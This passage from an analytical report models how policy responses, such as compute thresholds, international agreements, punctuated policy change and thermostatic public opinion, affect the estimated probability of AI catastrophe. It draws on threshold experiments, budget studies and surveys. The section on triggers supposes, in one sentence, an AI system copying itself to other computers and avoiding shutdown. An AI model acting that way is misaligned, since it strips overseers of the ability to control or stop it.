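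In other results, too, the proportional fall in cumulative hazard changes little with the starting risk. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* examines a policy that moves compute from customers to safety research, mostly early in takeoff, without slowing capability research. The policy lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent, and in both cases the cumulative hazard falls by a little under half. Among the three racing companies, the best common rule lowers a 25 percent risk to 3.8 percent.

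Agreements between countries are more sensitive to the baseline risk. *Agreements Have a Clock* bases its limit of 18.9 months on milder risks, chosen to represent how governments see the stakes. With the scenario's own risks and a 75 percent baseline, governments can sustain an agreement only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, resuming the race would be so dangerous that neither side would believe the other's threat to do so. With a 25 percent baseline, the threat is credible from the start, but governments gain less by avoiding a race, and the agreement holds only until month 0.1. A forecaster who lowers the baseline risk may therefore also need to lower the probability that governments keep a pause in place.

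## Experiments and calculations on triggers close to the danger point

The hazard in the earlier calculations grew smoothly with capability. Some dangers may instead begin at a particular level, for example when an AI system first becomes able to copy itself to other computers and avoid being shut down. If the policy response also begins all at once, the outcome depends on whether the response or the danger comes first.

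Some evidence suggests that changes may be sharp. Kolt and colleagues compare the sudden appearance of new abilities in AI models to water freezing, and note that OpenAI's o3 model solved more than 25 percent of the problems on a difficult mathematics test where earlier models had solved 2 percent. However, a jump in a test score need not mean a jump in danger. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, describes a simple mathematical model in which a system is safe below a critical value and moves abruptly to a harmful state above it, so small changes near that value greatly affect the chance of extreme harm. Perrier does not specify what the critical quantity would be in a real AI system, so a sharp danger level is still an assumption.

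### The margin between trigger and danger

The *effective trigger* is the capability AI has actually reached when the response takes effect. A lag or an underestimate of capability raises it above the written trigger. The margin, m, is the danger level minus the effective trigger, measured in doublings of capability. If m is positive, the response takes effect before AI reaches the danger level.

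Suppose that crossing the danger level without a response carries a 50 percent risk of catastrophe, and that an active response removes this risk entirely. If the estimate of the margin has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of σ doublings, then

P = 0.5 × Φ(-m/σ),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. With an error of 0.5 doublings, a margin of +1 gives 0.5 × Φ(-2), or about 1 percent. A margin of 0 gives 25 percent and a margin of -1 gives 49 percent.

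Two doublings of capability therefore separate a negligible risk from almost the full risk. If capability doubles every six months, a forecaster who overlooks a one-year lag will estimate the risk at 1 percent when the correct figure is 49 percent.

In practice, nobody knows where the danger level is. If it is uncertain by 2 doublings, combining that with the error of 0.5 doublings gives σ = √(0.5² + 2²) = 2.06, and the average risk changes much more gradually with the margin.

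| Planned margin (doublings) | Risk if the danger level is known | Risk if it is uncertain by 2 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| -1 | 49% | 34% |
| 0 | 25% | 25% |
| +1 | 1% | 16% |
| +2 | Under 0.1% | 8% |
| +3 | Under 0.1% | 4% |
| +4 | Under 0.1% | 1% |

The risk still has a sharp edge for any given danger level, even though the average over possible levels does not. With a planned margin of +1, there is a 57 percent chance that the danger level lies where the risk is below 5 percent, and a 21 percent chance that it lies where the risk is above 45 percent. Only the remaining 22 percent falls in between, so research that located the danger level would probably move the estimate close to 0 or close to 50 percent.

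A gradual response makes the risk in each individual case change less abruptly with the margin. Suppose the response removes a share of the risk that rises evenly from none to all over four doublings, centred on the old trigger. If the danger level is known, margins of +1, 0 and -1 leave risks of 12.5, 25 and 37.5 percent. The risk is lower than with the step response if the response comes late, and much higher if it comes in time. When the danger level is uncertain by 2 doublings, the two forms give almost the same average risk at +1, about 17 percent for the gradual response and 16 for the step. A forecaster who is very unsure where danger begins therefore gains little from settling the form of a response centred on a given trigger.

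### Games with a hidden danger point

These calculations assume that somebody responds. Uncertainty about the danger level might also make people less willing to act, and experimenters have tested this with games about climate tipping points.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, divided 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on up to 20 poker chips for the group, ten at €0.10 and ten at €1, plus €20 that could not be spent on chips. Every chip earned each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought too few chips to reach a threshold, each member lost €15. The students first made non-binding proposals for a group target and non-binding pledges of their own contributions, then decided once how many chips to buy. The instructions did not mention climate change.

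In some groups the threshold was 150 chips. In others a computerised wheel picked it after everyone had contributed, with every number from 100 to 200 equally likely. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) added 300 students and three narrower ranges.

They had calculated in advance where cooperation should fail. An expensive chip costs €1 and returns €0.05 to its buyer, for a net cost of €0.95. If the threshold could lie anywhere in a range R chips wide, one more chip within that range lowers the chance of the €15 loss by 1/R, which is worth €15/R to the buyer. The purchase pays only if

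15/R ≥ 0.95, so R ≤ 15.8.

The group gains ten times as much from each chip as one student does, so buying enough to be safe was best for the group in every version. But when the width exceeded 15.8, each student did better by letting others pay.

| Threshold (chips) | Average group contribution | Groups certain to avoid the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| 150, size of loss uncertain | 156 | 10 of 10 |
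| 145 to 155 | 154 | 4 of 10 |
| 140 to 160 | 117 | 0 of 10 |
| 135 to 165 | 113 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200, size of loss uncertain | 80 | 0 of 10 |

When the threshold lay between 145 and 155 chips, the six groups that were not certain to escape the loss still had a 30 to 80 percent chance of doing so. When the range was 140 to 160, no group had any chance, because the highest group total was 139. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm. In the two groups that failed with a known threshold, a single student had contributed far less than promised.

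Students also kept their promises less often when the threshold was uncertain. When it was known to be 150, 98 percent contributed at least what they had pledged, compared with 18 percent when it could be anywhere between 100 and 200. Groups facing the uncertain threshold proposed higher targets, averaging 166 chips, but bought fewer than half that number.

In an estimate of AI catastrophe, the danger level and the response may therefore not be independent. In the earlier example, a planned margin of +1 gave a 16 percent risk, assuming governments would definitely respond. If uncertainty about the danger level leaves only an even chance that they act at all, the risk is 33 percent.

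### Warnings during the game

Real governments can watch one another and change course, so Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) ran a ten-round version of the game in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. They put 240 people into groups of six and gave each person $40. A group whose total contributions fell short of a threshold lost 90 percent of its remaining money. The threshold was either $120 or a random amount from $0 to $240. Halfway through, some groups facing the random threshold received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range.

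| Information about the threshold | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|
| Known to be $120 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | 42% |
| Narrowed to $84 to $156 | 38% |
| Narrowed to $108 to $132 | 61% |

The narrow warning clearly raised contributions in the second half, but with ten groups in each version, the rise from 42 to 61 percent could be due to chance. Only two of the ten groups that received the warning contributed the $132 needed to be safe, although an equal share of $132 was just $2 more per member than an equal share of $120.

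Uncertainty looks less damaging here than in the single-round game, partly because of the design. When the range starts at $0, every dollar reduces the risk, so an average contribution of $101 automatically gives a 42 percent chance of success. The first 100 chips do not reduce the risk when the range is 100 to 200 chips.

A warning can also reveal that the danger is closer than people thought. Hurlstone, White and Newell, in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, tested this with 750 adults recruited online, in groups of five. All groups succeeded when they knew the threshold was 100 tokens, but only 64 percent reached a known threshold of 150, which required three quarters of their money. When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, 28 percent reached 150. Other groups began with an expected threshold of 100 and learned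 halfway through that it was really about 150. Among these, 28 percent of the groups given a moderately precise warning reached 150, compared with 36 percent of those given a very precise one.

The groups responded to the warnings by contributing much more. But a group that had contributed about 60 tokens by the halfway point needed another 90, and the rules allowed at most 100 in the remaining rounds, so it would fall short if its members held back more than about 10. A government that learns late that AI is closer to a danger level than it believed could be in the same position.

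### From students to states and companies

The games provide good evidence that people who would cooperate to avoid a known danger point may stop cooperating when its position is uncertain, even if they understand the stakes and can talk beforehand. The online sample makes it less likely that only students behave this way, although uncertainty did not lower contributions when the expected threshold was only 100 tokens.

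The percentages cannot be applied to governments. With only ten groups, zero successes is compatible with a true success rate of about a quarter. The players were equals who risked small sums, whereas states have elections, armies and different amounts to lose. An AI company may also expect a large profit from moving first, which no player in these games could earn. But a handful of leading AI companies might coordinate more easily than ten strangers, and governments can inspect and punish.

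Punishment matters more when the danger point is uncertain, because a known danger point partly replaces it. In Barrett's *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, which provides the theory behind the experiments, the threat of catastrophe enforces an agreement when avoiding the threshold is valuable enough. If the threshold is too uncertain for that, Barrett and Dannenberg recommend that countries create their own penalties, as the Montreal Protocol did with trade restrictions to protect the ozone layer. Similarly, legislators can set a legal trigger for AI at a line everyone can see and attach a penalty to it, even though nobody knows where the danger begins.

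### Training-compute thresholds in law

Legislators have usually based the threshold on the amount of computing used to train a model, counted in basic arithmetic operations. The EU's AI Act uses 10^25 operations to identify general-purpose models with systemic risk, and a US executive order, since rescinded, used 10^26 (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*).

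California adopted the 10^26 threshold in SB 53 in September 2025. New York passed its RAISE Act that December and amended it in March 2026 to match California's law more closely, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. Illinois has since enacted a frontier AI law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Crossing the threshold therefore mainly triggers paperwork and scrutiny. These duties may lead a company to find and fix a danger, but the margin calculation assumes a much stronger response that removes the whole risk.

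Computing is a convenient signal because a developer can estimate it before training starts, but its link to danger is looser. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) points out that developers have trained sophisticated models with less computing than their predecessors needed, which may make computing thresholds less relevant to regulators' goals. Suppose better methods halve the computing needed for a dangerous ability every year. A fixed trigger that starts at half the danger level will equal it after one year and be twice as high after two. In the example with a known danger level, the risk rises from 1 to 25 to 49 percent without any change in the law.

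Both state laws count the computing used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) after a model's main training, so these stages can bring a model over the threshold, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes. New York's original definition also included some models made by *distillation*, in which a developer trains a new model to imitate a stronger one. Such models were covered if their computing cost more than $5 million, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). The amendment removed that clause, so a distilled model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations now falls outside the definition, however capable it is. The laws also do not count the computing a model uses while answering questions, although Kolt and colleagues describe how more of it has given models new abilities.

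### What experts think of the alternatives

In autumn 2024, Schuett and colleagues asked 166 experts from government, industry, universities and civil society about 98 statements on thresholds. The experts answered on a scale from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and the table shows the averages.

| Basis of the threshold | Such thresholds should exist | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 0.28 | Cannot establish unacceptable risk on its own (1.20) |
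| Capabilities and safeguards | 1.13 | Tests of models are too limited (1.21) |
| Probability and severity of harm | 1.07 | No reliable way to estimate risk (1.23) |

The experts preferred signals closer to the danger, but doubted that anyone could measure them well. In the margin calculation, measuring a signal poorly raises the risk as much as using a signal that predicts the danger poorly. If regulators can count computing exactly, but the danger level in terms of computing is uncertain by 2 doublings, the average risk at a margin of +1 is 15 percent. At the same margin, a capability test with a measurement error of 1 doubling and a danger level uncertain by 1 doubling gives 12 percent. With a measurement error of 2 doublings, the test would be worse than counting computing.

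Companies might also train or present a model so that it stays under a threshold. The experts agreed that any measure can lose its value once it becomes a target (1.20), and agreed more strongly that companies may understate risks (1.44). They were neutral on whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically block a release (0.00), mainly because risk estimates are unreliable. A modeller who represents a risk threshold as a strict step therefore assumes a rule that these experts did not endorse.

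Respondents outside industry tended to support using computing to select models for closer examination (average 0.79), while those in the private sector leaned slightly against it (average -0.17). The survey had no question on whether thresholds are a good idea, and its wording may have suggested that they are. It also predates all three state laws.

### The price of a wide margin

A lower trigger is safer but causes more false alarms. One participant in a public consultation run alongside the survey warned that a low computing threshold would subject too many models to scrutiny, while a high one would be "a decorative measure". Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) points out that the number of models above a fixed threshold grows as computing improves and investment continues.

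In late 2026 this became a dispute over a proposed federal threshold of 10^25 operations. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that the costs would fall on smaller developers and favour richer laboratories. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he put the leading models at roughly 10^27 operations, a hundred times the threshold.

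Lowering a computing threshold tenfold adds 3.3 doublings of margin. If a trigger at 10^26 sat exactly at the best estimate of the danger level, with an uncertainty of 2 doublings, moving it to 10^25 would cut the average risk from 25 percent to just under 3 percent, provided the response removed the danger. If training compute doubles every six months, the response would also start about 20 months earlier. If the danger began two doublings later than expected, the rules would apply for 32 months before they were needed.

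Whether 20 months is too early depends on what the trigger sets off. Filing a safety report 20 months early is a small burden compared with halting development for 20 months. Kolt and colleagues argue that when harm spreads quickly, the losses from delay often multiply, while the losses from acting early only add up. This supports a wide margin for measures that impose little burden. It is less convincing for a long halt, which could let a less careful rival take the lead. In Gan's simulations, some pauses began too early to keep later hazard below the ceiling.

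New York and California apply their strictest duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. This spares small companies the cost of those duties, but a developer's revenue doesn't show how dangerous its models are.

Regulators could instead use a low computing threshold to require tests, and restrict only the models that fail them. With a margin of +4 and a danger level uncertain by 2 doublings, the average risk would be about 1 percent if the tests caught every dangerous model, and about 6 percent if they missed one in ten. Most of that 6 percent would come from models the tests missed, so lowering the threshold further would hardly help.

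## Budget and agenda records that show policy changing in jumps

A legal threshold for AI sets in advance the level at which a government must act. Most policies have no such threshold, but they still tend to stay nearly the same for years and then change a great deal in a short time. In the early 1990s, the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones proposed *punctuated equilibrium theory* to explain this pattern. If AI regulation follows it, forecasters should expect something like a step response, but they won't know the trigger and so can't predict the date.

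### Why policy stays still and then moves

Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, start from the premise that a government's leaders can attend to only a few of the thousands of issues it faces at a time. They leave the rest to communities of specialists. A single interest that dominates such a community has a *policy monopoly*, which rests on control of the relevant institutions and on a simple, favourable public image. The specialists make small adjustments and resist larger ones.

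American civilian nuclear power had a policy monopoly while people associated it with economic progress and technical expertise. The monopoly began to collapse when opponents drew attention to accidents and environmental damage. When the public image of an issue changes like this, politicians and groups who had ignored it get involved. Most of them want change, and their involvement attracts more attention.

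Crime policy changed in a similar way in the late 1960s. The US federal government played a modest role in crime policy until press coverage, public concern and congressional hearings all increased at once. Congress passed a major crime law in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Crime was rising at the time, but Baumgartner, Jones and their co-authors could not tell which of the three kinds of attention increased first, because each reinforced the others.

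Institutions add *friction*, meaning the difficulty of reaching a decision when several chambers, parties or officials have to agree. Friction blocks weak demands for change, and the unmet demands accumulate. When the pressure overcomes the friction, the government responds to the backlog as well as to the latest problem. The researchers who proposed the theory compare this to an earthquake, in which stress builds for years while two plates stick together.

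### The budget evidence

Budgets are a good place to look for this pattern because they record many decisions in the same unit. Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues (2009), in *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets*, examined national budgets in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Denmark and Belgium, along with the budgets of US states and Danish local governments. They found that annual changes follow a power function. The number of changes larger than x percent is

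N(x) = k × x^(-α),

where k and α are constants that they estimated from the data.

If α is 2, changes above 80 percent are one sixteenth as common as changes above 20 percent. Under a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 percent, they would be about one five-thousandth as common.

Most programmes get roughly what they got the year before, but a few grow or shrink enormously, so a graph of budget changes has a sharp central peak and fat tails. Moderate changes are rarer than under a bell curve. Jones and colleagues found the pattern in both presidential and parliamentary systems. It was weaker in local governments, and increases were more abrupt than cuts.

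If governments respond in proportion to many separate problems, policy changes should roughly follow a bell curve, because the sum of many independent influences tends towards that shape. Jones and Baumgartner (2005) demonstrated this in *A Model of Choice for Public Policy* by simulating a government that responded to five indicators, none of which followed a bell curve. Kurtosis is 3 for a bell curve and higher for distributions with fatter tails. When the simulated government weighted all five indicators equally, the kurtosis of its decisions was 2.94, but when it gave one indicator 80 percent of the weight, the kurtosis rose to 5.65. Focusing too much on one problem at a time can therefore create fat tails without any institutional friction.

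### Friction at different stages

In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective*, Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues (2009) compared stages of policymaking within three countries. They collected 32 data series, including American spending in 62 categories from 1947 to 2003 and Danish central government spending from 1971 to 2003. They expected friction to be lowest in elections and news coverage, higher in parliamentary and executive business, and highest in budgets.

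The table averages their scores for L-kurtosis, a more stable version of kurtosis that is about 0.12 for a bell curve.

| Country | Elections, news and protests | Parliamentary and executive business | Budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Belgium | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| Denmark | 0.25 (elections only) | 0.29 | 0.46 |

None of the 32 series followed a bell curve. Baumgartner and colleagues conclude that policy becomes more abrupt at each stage, but on this measure only budgets show a large increase. American statutes score 0.25, the same as presidential elections, and Belgian laws score 0.29. Executive orders fit the theory better. American orders, which a president can issue with a single signature, score 0.25, while Belgian orders, which the whole cabinet has to adopt, score 0.32.

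AI safety rules are mostly laws and executive orders, so the budget figures probably exaggerate how abruptly they will change.

### A response function with friction

Jones and Baumgartner turned the theory into a simulation. In each period, the government receives a random signal that represents new problems or good news. If the signal plus the backlog from earlier periods exceeds a friction level, C, the government responds in full. Otherwise it responds to only a fraction of the signal, λ, and the rest joins the backlog. Good news can reduce the backlog, so some problems fade before they get a full response. The simulation ran for a million periods at each setting and produced fat tails whenever friction was substantial.

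An estimate of AI catastrophe can use a simpler version, with λ set to zero at first. Let s(t) be the new pressure for regulation in month t and X the accumulated pressure:

X(t) = X(t-1) + s(t),

r(t) = 0 until X first reaches C, and r(t) = r_max from then on.

The response is a step in accumulated pressure. Its date is random because the monthly pressure is random. If s has an average of μ and a standard deviation of σ, and the months are independent, the jump comes after C/μ months on average. The standard deviation of its date is roughly

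√(C × σ² / μ³).

Suppose μ is 1, σ is 2 and C is 24. The jump then comes in month 24 on average, with a standard deviation of almost 10 months. It has about a 30 percent chance of coming before month 18 and an 11 percent chance of coming after month 36, when the period in the illustrative hazard model ends. In that model, a response certain to start in month 24 leaves a 23.7 percent probability of catastrophe. If the date is random instead, the average probability is about 26 percent, because a late jump adds more risk than an equally early one removes.

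Small measures can postpone the jump. If the government meets 40 percent of each month's pressure with minor rules, only 60 percent accumulates, and X takes 40 months on average to reach 24. A major law that would have arrived in month 24 would then typically come after the three-year period ends. To reduce risk as much as that law, the minor rules would have to remove about 61 percent of the hazard from the first day. Reporting requirements are unlikely to do that on their own, but they might still reduce risk overall if they uncover evidence that adds to the pressure for stronger rules. The simulation leaves out this effect.

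### One average for two very different outcomes

A starker example has only two possible dates. Suppose there is an even chance that a major law takes effect in month 18, as soon as AI reaches half of the capability scale, and an even chance that it comes too late to matter. The average probability of catastrophe is

0.5 × 18.1 + 0.5 × 50.0 = 34 percent.

The 34 percent figure is almost the same as the 33.7 percent for a step response with a lag known to be 12 months. But the possible outcomes are 18 and 50 percent, and 34 percent matches neither, a problem it shares with the average of Greenblatt's two extremes.

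Forecasters who expect a 12-month lag learn nothing from the absence of a law in month 19, but those who expect a random jump with these two dates learn that the law will come too late. They should then raise their estimate for the whole period from 34 to 50 percent.

Shortening a lag of known length always lowers the risk, but if policy changes in a random jump, faster procedures do little unless they make early action more likely. Raising the chance of an early law from 50 to 80 percent would lower the average risk to 24.5 percent.

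Precautions that don't depend on legislators matter most if the law comes late. If developers independently halve the remaining hazard, the risk falls from 50 to 29 percent without a timely law, and from 18 to just under 10 percent with one. A developer planning for the average of the two cases would underestimate how much its own precautions matter without a timely law.

### Other explanations for the fat tails

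Budget changes may not follow a power law. Fatke (2019), in *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods*, reanalysed 204 annual changes in US federal spending. A power law was consistent with the largest 60 changes, but exponential, log-normal and Weibull curves fitted them about equally well. There were too few extreme changes to choose between the curves.

This weakens the claim of a general law more than it weakens the case for sudden responses. In the hazard calculation, a response can remove at most r_max, so the exact frequency with which budgets triple or quadruple makes little difference.

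A more serious objection is that the problems governments respond to may themselves have a fat-tailed distribution. *Punctuated equilibrium or incrementalism in policymaking* (2019) points out that fat tails in policy changes are evidence of disproportionate responses only if these inputs follow a bell curve, and shows that the usual argument that they do requires their variance to stay constant over time. If the standard deviation of the inputs is five times as large in one year out of ten as in the other nine, their kurtosis is about 16 even if they follow a bell curve within each year. A government that responded to them in exact proportion would then seem to change policy in jumps.

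Comparing budgets with laws in the same country partly answers this objection. A country's parliament and its budget process face the same events, so turbulent years alone don't easily explain why budgets change more abruptly than laws. Such years could still explain much of the fat tail that all the series share.

Policy may also jump because governments follow fashions or copy one another. Baumgartner and colleagues acknowledge that such cascades could produce sudden changes even when decisions are easy to make. News coverage shifts abruptly, although editors can easily change subject. The friction simulation also produced fewer extreme changes than real budgets, which Jones and Baumgartner attribute mainly to its lack of cascades. A cascade could bring AI rules soon after one influential country adopts them, without the long build-up that friction requires.

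### From budgets to AI rules

Legislators revisit budgets every year, while a safety law usually stays in force until somebody changes it. A large percentage change in a budget may also matter little if the programme is small. The records for laws are no more useful to a forecaster, because they track the share of new laws on each subject and not how strict those laws are, so a year with many weak AI laws would count as a jump, while a year with one very strong law might not. A forecaster can't get a value for C or r_max from any of these series.

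The theory also can't predict when policy will jump. Baumgartner and colleagues stress that the level of friction changes, rising when a war or an economic crisis occupies the government and falling when a related issue already has its attention. Elections are also a poor guide to timing. They cite work by John and Jennings on the British government's annual statement of priorities, in which only six of the 27 largest shifts came in a new government's first year.

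The theory also does not predict the direction of a jump. Politicians who come to see AI mainly as a source of economic growth could abruptly block regulation. If half of the early jumps in the two-date example blocked regulation and left the hazard unchanged, the average risk would be 42 percent instead of 34 percent. A forecaster must also decide whether the new policy will last, since attention usually shifts to other issues after a jump.

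The record of AI policy is too short to produce a distribution like the one for budgets, which in the American case rests on more than 3,000 annual changes. Individual cases can still show whether the proposed mechanism is plausible. Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, finds that the UK changed its approach to governing AI after the release of prominent generative models in late 2022 and early 2023 led to talk of an existential threat. This resembles the change of image in the nuclear case and suggests that a perceived crisis can change policy before a disaster occurs, although a change of approach may reduce the hazard very little.

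*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2025) studies policy subsystems and partisan triggers in early American AI policymaking, which at first appeared bipartisan. If the parties divide over AI, friction could rise at the same time as pressure for change. That would delay a jump in policy or make it depend on who is in power.

AI may also change how pressure reaches governments. In *The Death of Policy Process Theories*, Lemor argues that punctuated equilibrium theory assumes people produce political information, identifiable gatekeepers filter it, and it reflects authentic public opinion. If machine-generated messages make real alarm hard to distinguish from noise, politicians might discount both, and more pressure would have to build before they acted. They might also react to a false alarm. Because Lemor's argument is theoretical, it gives forecasters a reason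 to widen the range of possible dates for government action, but not to shift it earlier or later.

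## Opinion surveys and the thermostatic model

Pollsters regularly ask whether governments are doing too much or too little about AI, and the answers give a rough measure of the pressure for regulation. The political scientist Christopher Wlezien compared the public to a thermostat. In this *thermostatic model*, people call for more policy when the government does less than they want and stop once it has done enough. If AI policy works this way, it follows public concern with a delay that depends on how quickly politicians close the gap between current policy and what people want.

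### The two equations

Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, defined the public's demand for more policy, R, as the preferred level of policy, P*, minus the actual level, P:

R = P* - P.

Demand can fall because people want less or because the government has done more. Wlezien's equation covers only the public. Soroka and Wlezien (2004), in *Degrees of Democracy*, added one for the government, in which the change in policy depends on the previous year's demand, the party in power and other influences. Without those other influences, and with everything in the same units, it becomes

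P(t) - P(t-1) = m × [P*(t-1) - P(t-1)],

where m is the fraction of the gap that the government closes each year.

### Evidence from public spending

The General Social Survey asks Americans whether the country spends too little, too much or about the right amount on defence, health and other programmes. Wlezien subtracted the percentage answering "too much" from the percentage answering "too little", and compared yearly changes in this net demand with the money Congress approved from 1977 to 1991. No survey measured the level of spending Americans preferred, so Wlezien estimated it. For defence he used their dislike of the Soviet Union, and for social programmes he used their economic expectations.

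When Congress raised defence funding by 1 percent, net demand for defence spending fell by 2.70 points. A 1 percent rise in total social funding lowered net demand for social spending by only 0.18 points. People reacted more to total social funding than to the budgets of individual programmes, and Wlezien found no reliable reaction to spending on crime, foreign aid or space.

Soroka and Wlezien extended the analysis to the United Kingdom and Canada. The public reacted to spending most clearly in the UK and least in Canada, where provinces share responsibility for many programmes. US spending followed public demand in five of six areas, while British spending followed it only in defence and health, and Canadian spending only in welfare and health. *Political Institutions and the Opinion-Policy Link*, which covers 17 countries, also supports the thermostatic model and finds that political institutions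 matter.

The American results give a rough value for m. An extra $1 billion of defence spending lowered net demand by 0.21 points, and each point of net demand raised the next year's spending by $0.47 billion. A gap of $1 billion therefore led to a correction of about $0.10 billion, so m was about 0.10. The same calculation gives 0.07 for education, 0.08 for health, 0.19 for the environment and 0.29 for welfare. These values may be too low, because people may take more than a year to react fully to a change in spending.

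### When the danger keeps rising

Suppose people want regulation in proportion to the danger from AI, and the level they want rises by a fixed amount, d, each year. If policy closes a fraction, m, of the gap between the actual level and the level people want each year, it eventually rises by d each year too, and the gap settles at d/m. Policy is then 1/m years behind what people want, or four years if m is 0.25.

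The thermostat is therefore a linear response with an average lag of 1/m years. The lag is spread out, because the government meets part of each new demand within a year and the rest over many years.

If the preferred level instead grows by a fraction g each year, policy settles at a fixed share, f, of it. To keep that share, policy must grow by f × g while the government closes m × (1 - f) of the gap. Setting these equal gives

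f = m / (m + g).

If the preferred level doubles every year, g is 1, and with m = 0.25 policy settles at a fifth of what people want.

| Growth of the preferred level | m = 0.10 | m = 0.25 | m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3% a year | 70% | 85% | 96% |
| Doubles every two years | 19% | 38% | 71% |
| Doubles every year | 9% | 20% | 50% |
| Doubles every six months | 3% | 8% | 25% |

If the level of policy people want grows by 4.3 percent a year, Wlezien's estimate for defence spending, a government that closes a tenth of the gap between actual and preferred policy each year can provide 70 percent of what people want. If the preferred level doubles every year, the same government can provide only 9 percent. Even a government that closes the whole gap every year would then provide only half, because it is meeting the previous year's demand.

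If m exceeds 1, policy overshoots. With a constant preferred level, the gap is multiplied by 1 - m each year, so at m = 1.5 a gap of 1 becomes -0.5 and then 0.25. The spending estimates of m are far below 1. However, a further delay in passing laws can cause overshoot at lower values of m, as in the earlier delay equation.

The illustrative three-year hazard path shows what a slow thermostat does to the probability of catastrophe. Suppose the public wants the linear response from that example, which removes 80 percent of the hazard by the end, and policy starts from nothing. If the government closes the gap continuously at a rate of m a year, then after t years it removes

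(0.8/3) × [t - (1 - e^(-mt))/m]

of the hazard. At m = 1, the probability of catastrophe is 34.6 percent, close to the 35.9 percent for a fixed one-year lag. At m = 0.25, it is 44.2 percent, compared with 23.1 percent if policy matched demand immediately and 50 percent with no response at all. By the end of the third year, the slower government removes only 24 percent of the hazard.

### Whether people notice policy

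The thermostatic model works only if people know roughly what the government has done. In *Beyond the Thermostat*, Coggins, Stimson and colleagues argue that most people don't follow policy and instead infer it from the president's party. On this account, these people assume that a Democratic president is expanding government and a Republican is shrinking it, and their preferences then move in the opposite direction.

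To test this, Coggins and colleagues measured whether American opinion moves away from the president's party. It did in 20 of 21 long opinion series on issues that consistently divide the parties, and about half of those movements were statistically significant. On ten issues without a lasting party divide, they found no significant movement away from the president's party. Opinion on science and technology, one of the ten, moved slightly towards it.

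In *What moves (spending) mood?* (2025), Van Hauwaert, Wlezien and Carlin tested the two explanations together on US social spending from 1976 to 2019. Net demand was about 3 points lower under Democratic presidents, but people also reacted to total social spending, and allowing for the president's party hardly weakened that reaction. Changes in a programme's own budget had no reliable effect across the four areas studied. People therefore seem to notice the general direction of policy but few of the details. They may learn that direction from the news. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022), Soroka and Wlezien said that television and newspaper coverage gives a good signal of where national policy is heading.

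The public may find technical AI rules hard to judge. If people overestimate how much a law does, they stop asking for more too early. For example, they might want to remove 60 percent of the hazard and believe a new law does so when it removes only 20 percent. If they don't notice the law, their demand stays high, and politicians may keep adding rules after reaching the level people wanted.

State laws could cause similar confusion in the United States. Wlezien and Soroka (2010) found that Canadians' demand for federal welfare spending responded equally to federal and provincial spending. Americans who hear about California's AI law might ask less of Congress, even though that law mostly requires transparency and reporting. State legislatures also differ in how closely they follow their voters. *The thermostatic model of responsiveness in the American States* (2013) finds that spending on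 education and welfare follows state opinion only where the legislature is highly professionalized.

### What surveys on AI show

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two waves of a US survey, with about 1,300 adults in each and 1,241 people in both. Its question on regulation asks whether the government has done too little, too much or about the right amount, which is the form the thermostatic model requires.

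| Answer | February–March 2026 | June–July 2026 | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little government regulation of AI | 65.4% | 67.9% | +2.5 (-2.1 to +7.2) |
| Too much government regulation of AI | 8.2% | 8.3% | +0.1 (-2.8 to +2.9) |
| AI will affect the US negatively | 41.9% | 39.5% | -2.4 (-7.2 to +2.4) |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 48.9% | 60.6% | +11.8 (+6.9 to +16.6) |

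Demand for regulation did not clearly change. Among people who answered both times, the share saying "too little" rose by 3.4 points, but that too is within sampling error. Stable demand could mean that neither the preferred nor the actual level of regulation moved, or that both rose together. The question also measures how many people want more regulation, not how much more they want. Someone who wanted slightly stricter rules in March and a complete halt in July would have given the same answer both times. The survey therefore gives no evidence that demand is growing in proportion to the danger, as the linear response assumes, but it can't rule this out.

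Opposition to local data centres rose sharply while governments were restricting them. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) notes that New York and Texas had paused permits for large data centres. According to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026), more than 530 counties and towns had restricted or banned them by August, and opposition had swung by 33 points in a year.

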